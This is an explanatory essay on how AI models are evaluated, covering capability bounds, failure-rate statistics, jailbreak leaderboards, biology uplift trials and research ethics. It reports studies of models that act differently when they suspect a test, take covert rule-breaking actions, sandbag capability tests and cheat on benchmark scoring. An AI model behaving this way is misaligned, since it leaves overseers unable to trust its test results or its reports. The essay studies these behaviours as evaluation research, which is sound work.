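In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list what an evaluator has to assume before treating a pass as evidence of safety. The evaluator must have considered every way the model could lead to serious harm. The test task must be one that any dangerous model could do, because otherwise a model might be unable to do the task and still cause harm in another way. The evaluator must also have elicited the model's abilities well enough. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

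The best reply is that many decisions don't need a true upper bound. A developer worried about misuse needs to know what attackers could get the model to do, and evaluators can have large advantages over attackers. The developer can give evaluators a version without safeguards, let them train it further on the dangerous task, and provide tools and expert help. If they still fail, a less well-equipped attacker will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but object that current evaluations are very likely to miss important threats or abilities, that a state might have more expertise than the evaluators, and that the evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the developer publishes them.

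A decision-maker also needs only enough confidence to choose, as the example of a developer deciding on safeguards showed. Evaluators can roughly gauge how much of a model's ability a test misses by increasing their effort in stages. If the score is still rising when time runs out, more effort would probably have raised it further. If several teams reach about the same score and then stop improving, it is more plausible that the model can't do much better, though a new technique could still raise the score.

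The reply is much weaker for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. That harm is limited by what the model can do by itself, and the model may be better at using its own abilities than any evaluator is at drawing them out.

### Telling a safe model from an incapable one

Tests of behaviour have a related problem, because a model can avoid harm just by being unable to do the task. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, studied this in agents that operate a phone for their users. Suppose a user asks for a song and the agent reaches a page demanding a paid subscription. A safe agent asks before paying, and an unsafe one taps the subscription button. A third agent spends no money, but only because it can't work out what to do and taps somewhere irrelevant.

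Tang and colleagues collected 700 such moments from real phone interactions in more than 130 apps. For each, they defined the safe and unsafe next actions and counted anything else as useless. They tested eight agents and based their main results on the 684 cases that a program could score. The results for four of the agents show the problem clearly. The last column, which adds the safe actions to the useless ones, gives the score a simpler test would give.

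| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | No harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

AutoGLM 9B chose the safe action less than a third as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it looks slightly safer on the last column alone. An update that made AutoGLM better at reading screens could make it more dangerous.

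To check that the third category really reflected inability, Tang and colleagues took away the agents' view of the screen, and useless actions became more common. Agents that did worse on ordinary phone tasks also tended to take more useless actions. The category would wrongly include any sensible action that nobody had listed as safe. Evaluators can still use the general method in other tests by pairing each risky task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, and treating restraint as evidence of safety only when the model could have done the risky task.

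### How many clean runs are enough

Tests of safeguards and behaviour sometimes end without a single failure. How much that proves depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

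(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a formula statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above this limit, n runs without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. After 300 clean runs the limit is 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 30,000 runs would give a limit of roughly 1 in 6,300.

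These numbers matter because popular products handle so many requests. A service that receives a million requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 will fail 100 times a day. But 30,000 runs may be too expensive if each is a long task for an agent, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapidly rising computing costs are already putting financial pressure on evaluators.

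Running the same few prompts again and again is cheaper to organise, but it yields less information because the runs are no longer independent. If a model handles a prompt safely once, it will probably do so again. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ measures how similar the results for the same prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 10 prompts, 30 runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 runs count as only about 19 independent runs. The upper limit is then about 15%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs are treated as independent. Adding new prompts usually helps more than repeating old ones.

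The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose one request in 1,000 is of a kind the evaluator never thought of, and the model fails on all requests of that kind. The true failure rate is then at least 0.1%, and the evaluator won't discover this by testing other requests, however many the model passes.

The problem is worse with attackers, because they look for the cases where a model fails. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test in which FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, made 1,500 attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as a success only if it unlocked more than three quarters of the harmful requests in some area, such as chemical weapons. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.2% on the success rate for each.

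But that figure describes attacks that FAR.AI assembled from publicly documented techniques, and the choice of attacks matters a great deal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, another of the models, 18 of the 1,000 attacks that FAR.AI put together at random succeeded (1.8%), compared with 231 of the 500 it put together with expert guidance (46%). An evaluator who tried only the random attacks would have greatly underestimated what a skilled attacker could do. FAR.AI therefore warns that meeting its standard does not make a model secure.

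The most direct way to test ordinary use is to take the test cases from real work. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. The sample is large enough to detect quite rare failures, and the tasks are realistic, at least for OpenAI's own staff. Customers may give the agent different work and supervise it less closely.

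### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make even a large, realistic sample misleading. The main evidence of it is that a model's written reasoning sometimes contains remarks that a situation looks artificial. During an experimental OpenAI training run reported in 2025, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A model may also act differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The model took these actions less often when they intervened on its reasoning to make it more aware of the evaluation, and more often when they made it less aware. The intervention matters because simply comparing suspicious and unsuspicious runs can mislead. Models may be most suspicious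 of the crudest scenarios, which could differ from the others in many ways.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the trend in its measured misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.9%. If it suspects one in 20.6% of runs, the measured rate is 4.0%, and at 80% it is 1%. The model would seem to have improved almost fivefold, although its behaviour outside tests had not changed.

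The doubt about the sandbox results for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 applies to other new models too. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some of Astra's apparently better-aligned behaviour may be a warning sign. That reading is possible, but if clean and bad results both count as warnings, the test is no longer informative. A critic who takes this view should name other evidence that would settle the question.

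Evaluators can report how often the model said it suspected a test, make their scenarios more realistic, and include records of real tasks. None of these fully solves the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, since a model that takes a scenario for a harmless game may do things it would not do if it thought real people were involved.

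A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Grey and Segerie cite research in which models could be made to do badly on such tests while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. Normal benchmark scores therefore can't rule out sandbagging, though this research doesn't show that released models do it unprompted.

One countermeasure is to train the model briefly on good examples of the task, which may bring out an ability it has been hiding. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models they had built to perform well only when given a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the full ability without the password. Such experiments also help estimate how many dangerous models a test would catch, because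 the researchers know in advance what the model can do. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this training requires examples, and nobody can supply them for an attack that humans have not yet discovered.

### Scoring a model that cheats

The evaluator still has to decide what counts as success, and models now also exploit weaknesses in the scoring. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past incidents in which agents scored well without doing the task, and identified eight recurring flaws in benchmark design. They turned these into a checklist for designers and built BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search a benchmark for loopholes. An evaluator can run such a search before the real test and close the loopholes it finds.

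Asking the model to play fair is not a reliable alternative. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes an experiment in which cheating occurred 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt also asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request clearly did not stop the cheating.

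Since some cheating will get through, the evaluator needs a way to detect it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods on programming problems where cheating was easy: extra tests that the model had not seen, a second language model that judged the solution, and a check on whether the agent had edited the test files. Measured against human review, the language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder, and people disagree about them too. In the phone study, two experts who independently classified 158 of the agents' responses agreed on 86.1%.

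After finding the cheating, the evaluator must decide how to count it, and the choice can greatly change the result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the number of hours it takes a skilled person. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve that relates success to length, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

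The estimates can differ so much because they treat cheating differently. If a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, solves 30 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 40, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 43% when the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 60% when cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, so counting cheating as success makes the curve cross 50% at a much longer task. METR has few tasks lasting 71 hours or more, so its two higher estimates also depend heavily on extrapolation.

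The right way to score cheating depends on the decision the test will inform. A company that wants to know how much work it can delegate should count cheating as failure, because it would not get the work it asked for. For someone assessing danger, that rule may understate the risk, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as successes makes sense only if the same loophole would exist outside the test. It is best to choose the main rule before the runs begin, as with the bar for a decision, and the evaluator can also publish the results under the other rules.

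## Testing people with and without the model

A high benchmark score can overstate the danger of misuse, because a person must also turn the model's answers into actions, which a benchmark doesn't test. Experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which people may not learn well from text.

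The score can also understate the danger. Most biology benchmarks record one answer to each question, but a determined person can spend days with several models, comparing their answers and going back for help whenever something fails. To find out how much a model adds, researchers have to test people with and without it.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, the comparison group works without the model. These people should still have all the help they could ordinarily get, such as search engines, textbooks and videos. Otherwise the measured uplift will include help that was available without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition in which the model does the task alone. This shows whether the people using the model contributed anything or simply passed on its output.

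Researchers assign people to the groups at random. If participants chose their group, the most motivated might all pick the model, and researchers couldn't separate the model's effect from the effect of motivation. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, which statistical analysis can account for.

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which group. In a drug trial, researchers can blind patients by giving the control group a dummy pill. Uplift trials have no equivalent for a chatbot, so participants know which group they are in and may work harder or give up sooner because of it. Researchers can still blind the people who score the results and analyse the data.

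Researchers should also choose the endpoint, the outcome that decides the trial, before the trial starts. Suppose a trial measures completion, speed and number of attempts on each of five tasks, which makes 15 comparisons. The usual test of statistical significance accepts a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real effect in each comparison. If the model has no effect and the comparisons are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will look significant, and a researcher who picks the endpoint afterwards could report that one as a real effect.

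Finally, the trial needs enough people. Its statistical power is the chance that it will give a significant result if the model really has an effect of a given size. When the endpoint is success or failure, the number of people needed in each group for 90% power is roughly:

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ is the rate with it. The 8.6 corresponds to 90% power and a 5% significance threshold in a test only for improvement. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 86 people in each group. With 25 in each group, the power is only about 46%, so the trial would miss this doubling of the success rate more than half the time.

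### The biology studies of 2024

OpenAI and RAND, a policy research institute, published trials in 2024 that tested how well people could plan and find information, with no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes both in a comparison of uplift studies (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI compared GPT-4 plus the web with the web alone, using 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant. RAND compared 15 teams and also found no significant difference. Its p-value was 0.64, so if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time.

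Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most uplift studies, including OpenAI's, have had too little statistical power for "no significant difference" to be read as "no danger". Behavioural science usually guards more against false positives than against missed effects. They think uplift studies should do the reverse, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

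Vaccaro and colleagues also criticise strict corrections for multiple comparisons. OpenAI used one such correction, Bonferroni, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%. In the example with 25 people per group, that would cut the power to detect a doubling from 46% to about 15%. But the correction does prevent false alarms, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without it.

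A small trial can still rule out a very large effect. With 25 people in each group, the power to detect a jump from 20% to 80% is above 99%, so a trial that finds no significant difference is good evidence against a jump of that size. But a non-significant result can't rule out every effect that matters. To address this, Vaccaro and colleagues propose equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would be too large and claim safety only if the results rule out an effect of that size or larger.

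### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group, ran a much larger trial in a laboratory between June and August 2025, with an ethics board's approval. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They describe the trial as the largest and longest randomised trial of how much large language models (LLMs) help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory.

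The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. It gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

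Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before Active Site divided them into two groups. An independent statistician made the random assignment. One group of 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Two coordinators who collected the samples knew who was in which group, but the people who scored the samples did not.

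Before the trial began, Active Site registered its endpoint as completion of all three tasks in the core sequence. After the trial ended, it lowered the success threshold for one of those tasks fivefold because it had given participants too little material to reach the original level. Such a late change would normally be a serious problem, but Active Site made it before learning which participants had used models, so it could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

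The table gives the main results. The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (registered endpoint) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells (one core task) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Core sequence, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
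| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the registered endpoint, but two more successes in that group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The interval runs from a success rate about three quarters lower to one more than two and a half times as high.

The models look more useful in the other analyses. The group with models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. This last result is weaker evidence, because people decide whether to keep attending, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

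Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that success on a typical task rose 1.4-fold, with an 86% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it should count for less than the registered one. But it uses much more of the data, and its estimate of a modest benefit is probably the best single summary of the trial.

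Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps. On 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the group without them. For each task, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the steps within a task come in order, so a group with more people at step three will usually have more at step four as well. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped novices get started and make progress, even if that progress seldom led to success.

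Records of how people worked suggest some reasons. People with models used them heavily, averaging 23 prompts a day, but the heaviest users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some procedures and wrong details for others. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if novices learn manual skills best by watching someone. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

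The trial received grants from two foundations and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the models' developers. Staff from some of the developers also advised on the design. The developers had an interest in a reassuring result, but the registered plan and the published analysis code limit how much that interest could have affected the main findings.

### What the null result ruled out

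This null result (a finding of no significant difference) was informative because it contradicted a forecast. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had predicted that 27% of the group with models and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Novices with mid-2025 models were far less capable in the laboratory than experts had expected.

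The internet group's result is much less surprising. If the true success rate were 12%, there would be about a 9% chance of five or fewer of the 76 people succeeding. The forecasters' figure for that group may have been roughly right or somewhat too high.

The forecasters expected models to raise the success rate by a factor of 2.25. The trial did not refute this, since 2.25 lies inside its interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters could have been right about the relative help from models even if they misjudged how difficult the tasks were.

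The trial could not settle that question because too few people succeeded in either group. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which require about 75 people per group by the power formula. At the rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Detecting that rise with 90% power would take about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part.

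Whether the result is reassuring therefore depends on how large an effect would change the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. The upper end of the registered endpoint's interval is well below five, so by that standard there is fairly strong evidence that these models fell short of a worrying effect, at least for tasks like these. A decision-maker who would act on a doubling would still not know whether to act.

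The difference in percentage points also matters. An increase from one success per million people to five per million is the same fivefold increase as from 10% to 50%, but has much smaller consequences. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the difference ran from a success rate 9.9 points lower with models to one 6.9 points higher. Even at the upper limit, models would have enabled only about seven more people in every hundred to complete the core sequence.

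Ratios are especially misleading when nobody in the comparison group succeeds, because calculating them means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating the infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked before. That is sensible if unaided novices can't do the task, but in a small trial, zero successes may be due to chance. If 5% of novices could succeed unaided, a comparison group of ten would have no successes 60% of the time.

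These figures don't measure the chance that a novice could make a dangerous virus. Active Site made success easier than it would be outside the study by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and not asking anyone to join the tasks into a complete project. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, better training in using models, or some relevant experience. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

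### Newer models and computer-based tasks

Participants in the trial mostly used older models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, and the public has had another year of practice using them. The model group's 5.2% is therefore a poor estimate of what novices could do with a model from late 2026. The internet group's 6.6% should stay accurate for longer because it doesn't depend on any model. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

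*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks, using models of the same generation. In the study, 57 novices attempted difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts using the internet on three of the four benchmarks that the experts had attempted.

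Since both studies used mid-2025 models, progress in AI can't explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed, since a model can supply most of the answer to a written problem but can't handle the equipment. The people and the measures also differed. Some of the 57 participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, and one study measured the increase in accuracy while the other measured the increase in completed tasks.

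The computer study also has a weaker design. Ten people did all the work on six of the eight benchmarks, so those results depend heavily on who they were. They switched between working with and without models in a fixed pattern rather than at random. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. The effect is large enough that these flaws probably don't explain all of it, but the exact multiple is less certain than the interval suggests.

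Models working alone often did better than novices working with them. The novices evidently did not use the models well, and may sometimes have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An uplift trial can therefore underestimate what a more skilled user would achieve, so there is good reason to test the model alone too. Safeguards did little to hold the novices back, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses.

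One way to keep up with new models is to predict uplift from benchmarks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression, an equation that estimates uplift from a model's scores on several benchmarks, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set limit. This would be far cheaper than running a trial for each release. But a regression on five benchmarks needs results from many more than five models, measured on comparable tasks, and the few existing trials differ in almost every respect. The gap between the laboratory and computer studies also shows how wrong a prediction could be if the trials behind it tested the wrong kind of task.

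### Large trials or close observation

Researchers disagree about whether larger, stricter trials are the answer. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of AI. The interviewees reported that models changed during studies, participants varied widely in their skill with AI, and it was hard to keep comparison groups from using it. The solutions they reported include systems for recording which model version each trial used and shared libraries of standard tasks.

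*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) turns such lessons into 33 guidelines for designing and reporting trials. One is to freeze the model version. Active Site instead gave participants new models as they came out. That is closer to how people use AI, but the result comes from a mixture of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

The guidelines also set a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues instead keep the 5% threshold and ask for more power. Under Active Site's original assumptions, the stricter threshold would have required about 130 people per group instead of 75, while raising the power to 95% would have required about 94. If a trial can't recruit more people, a stricter threshold makes it more likely to miss a real danger, so it suits a study of office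 productivity, where a false claim may be the main worry, better than a study of weapons.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reject the emphasis on statistical significance. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

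A difference of three successes to one on the first attempt would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the model had no effect. With five people in each group, the difference would have to be at least four successes to be significant at the 5% level. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in this field. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong, what they ask and how they use the equipment.

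In early sessions of the pilot, researchers observed that a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this error, which suggested that models could refuse to give detailed instructions for operating certain equipment as a possible safeguard. The pilot also showed that the procedure was too easy to reveal much uplift, because most people completed it without the model, although experts had helped those who got stuck.

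Their argument against hypothesis tests is less convincing. They say that nobody currently uses uplift studies for a simple decision to go ahead or stop. But as Zhang and colleagues note, Anthropic's trials, in which participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to that model. Such a decision requires knowing how big the effect is and how uncertain the estimate is, and a trial with ten people is too small to show this. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, since the standard remedy is random assignment with a large sample.

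Romero-Severson and colleagues want larger studies, but their rule for choosing the size gives numbers that are too small. They suggest taking the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the rule calls for at least 100 people with the model, which they consider enough to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would require about 300 people.

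The Active Site trial supports part of each position. Only a large comparison could have overturned the forecast, but the evidence that models helped people make progress came solely from the step-by-step records. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments and having everyone attempt each one, even after failing an earlier segment. In the Active Site trial, some tasks depended on success in others, so the trial produced less information about the dependent tasks. A future trial could register a measure of progress as its main endpoint, which would increase its statistical power without hundreds more participants.

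### Why there are so few trials

Uplift trials are slow and expensive. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier to research with people, followed by lack of funding and difficulty finding participants. After losing a grant, one interviewee abandoned a study that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. These are individual estimates, and the gap will be smaller for tests that run expensive agents for hours, but the difference in cost helps explain why a researcher would choose a benchmark.

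Professional habits matter too. In Bo and colleagues' survey, researchers in all the main disciplines valued studies with people more than they practised them, but technical researchers favoured them less strongly than researchers who study AI's social effects. Some junior researchers said their supervisors had discouraged such work. The team recruited mainly through one conference, and most respondents worked in North America or Europe. The interviewees were probably more sympathetic to studies with people than the field as a whole, so the survey may understate resistance to them.

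Bo and colleagues do not want every evaluation to include human participants. They warn of "human-washing", including people superficially to make a study look valid. A requirement to run uplift trials could encourage this if developers could satisfy it with a handful of volunteers and a finding of no significant difference. A regulator could guard against that by asking developers to specify, before the first participant starts, the smallest effect the trial is meant to detect and its power to detect it.

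## What research ethics requires for people who take part

Uplift trials require a lot from their participants. Hong and colleagues report that people in the Active Site trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours for the whole group. They handled living human cells while software recorded how they used their computers. One condition research ethics sets for asking people to do this is that somebody can learn something from the study.

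### The Belmont principles

American research ethics starts from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Its three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission had past abuses in mind, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from poor Black men to observe the course of syphilis. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces the full text in *Read the Belmont Report*.

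Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and giving extra protection to those less able to decide. Researchers must inform people, check they understand, and make sure nobody pressures them. The commission suggested telling people whatever a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know to decide whether to help further knowledge.

An employer that studies its own staff cannot easily rule out pressure to take part. The pilot at Los Alamos used ten employees, and Vaccaro and colleagues list a cybersecurity trial by Meta with 62 internal volunteers. An employee may worry that refusing will look bad, even if the manager would not hold it against them. Recruiting through someone outside the team and keeping refusals confidential would reduce the pressure.

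Pay can also pressure people if it is high enough to make them accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Active Site paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and people who left early kept their pay for the time they had spent. The bonus probably strengthened the trial's statistics by reducing dropouts, but a very large one could have kept someone in the laboratory who wanted to leave.

Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harming participants, maximize the benefits of the research, and minimize its risks. Reviewers should also ask whether the study needs human participants. An uplift trial usually does, but it would be hard to justify if testing the model alone had already settled the decision the trial was meant to inform.

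Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits. The commission warned against choosing people because they are easy to find or manipulate.

### The Common Rule and whom it binds

HHS still treats these principles as the basis of its regulations on research with people. The main regulation is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by intervening or interacting with them, or uses their identifiable private information or biological samples.

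An uplift trial normally meets both definitions, because it collects information about what its participants achieve in order to learn what similar people could achieve. A benchmark run on a model alone has no human subjects.

Under the Common Rule, an ethics board must approve the research before it starts. The board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Researchers must normally tell participants the purpose of the study, what they will do and for how long, the foreseeable risks, and that they can leave at any time.

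Some low-risk research is exempt from most of these requirements. This includes many surveys and some brief, harmless tasks for adults who agree beforehand. An hour of answering ordinary biology questions with a chatbot might qualify, but a study that puts participants in a laboratory for eight weeks would not.

But the rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own uplift trial can fall outside it, even if the same trial at a government laboratory would need approval. The company might also argue that it is testing a product to decide whether to release it, and so isn't seeking generalizable knowledge. That argument is weaker if the company then publishes the result as evidence of what novices can do with AI.

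The rule also excludes authorised operational activities that support intelligence, defence or other national security missions, and a government agency might put some tests of weapons uplift in that category.

State law sometimes fills the gap. Maryland, for example, requires anyone who does research on people to follow the federal regulations, whoever pays for it. Sweden's Ethical Review Act of 2003 covers both public and private research. Researchers must apply to a national authority for approval if, for instance, they handle sensitive personal data, use a method meant to affect participants physically or mentally, or create an obvious risk of harm. Doing such research without approval is a crime that can lead to prison. A Swedish company might therefore need approval for an uplift trial that an American company could run without any, although a short trial with harmless questions and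 no sensitive data might not need approval in Sweden either.

Independent researchers may not have access to an ethics board. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people as they supervised a simulated AI agent that sometimes did things nobody had asked for. People who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who approved each action separately, which is useful to know because one might expect the opposite. Yan paid for the study without institutional support and had no access to a board, so no board reviewed the study or determined that it was exempt.

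Yan still obtained consent, did not connect the agent to any real accounts, and removed identifying details from the published records. The study would probably have qualified for an exemption. But researchers are poor judges of their own studies, and an outside reader might have asked whether a consent screen about collaboration with an AI assistant told people enough.

### Whether an uninformative trial wrongs its participants

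To be ethical, a study must be worth doing and use sound methods, even when participants consent and the risk is low. *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) lists seven requirements, beginning with social or scientific value and scientific validity. A study lacks value if its question is trivial, it largely repeats proven results, or its findings are unlikely to reach anyone who could use them. It lacks validity if its methods can't answer the question. In either case, researchers expose people to risk and inconvenience without producing useful knowledge.

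In *Harms From Uninformative Clinical Trials* (2019), Deborah Zarin, Steven Goodman and Jonathan Kimmelman call a trial uninformative if its results are of no meaningful use to patients, clinicians, researchers or policymakers. To be informative, a trial needs an important open question, a design that can answer it, a realistic plan for recruiting enough people, proper conduct and analysis, and complete and prompt reporting. People volunteer partly to contribute to knowledge, so a trial that can't add to it violates the understanding on which they joined.

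The law requires less than this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a review board must check that a study's procedures are consistent with sound research design, and weigh its risks against its benefits and the importance of the knowledge it should produce. A board could reject an uplift trial on these grounds, but it would need someone who understands both the statistics and the decision the result is meant to inform.

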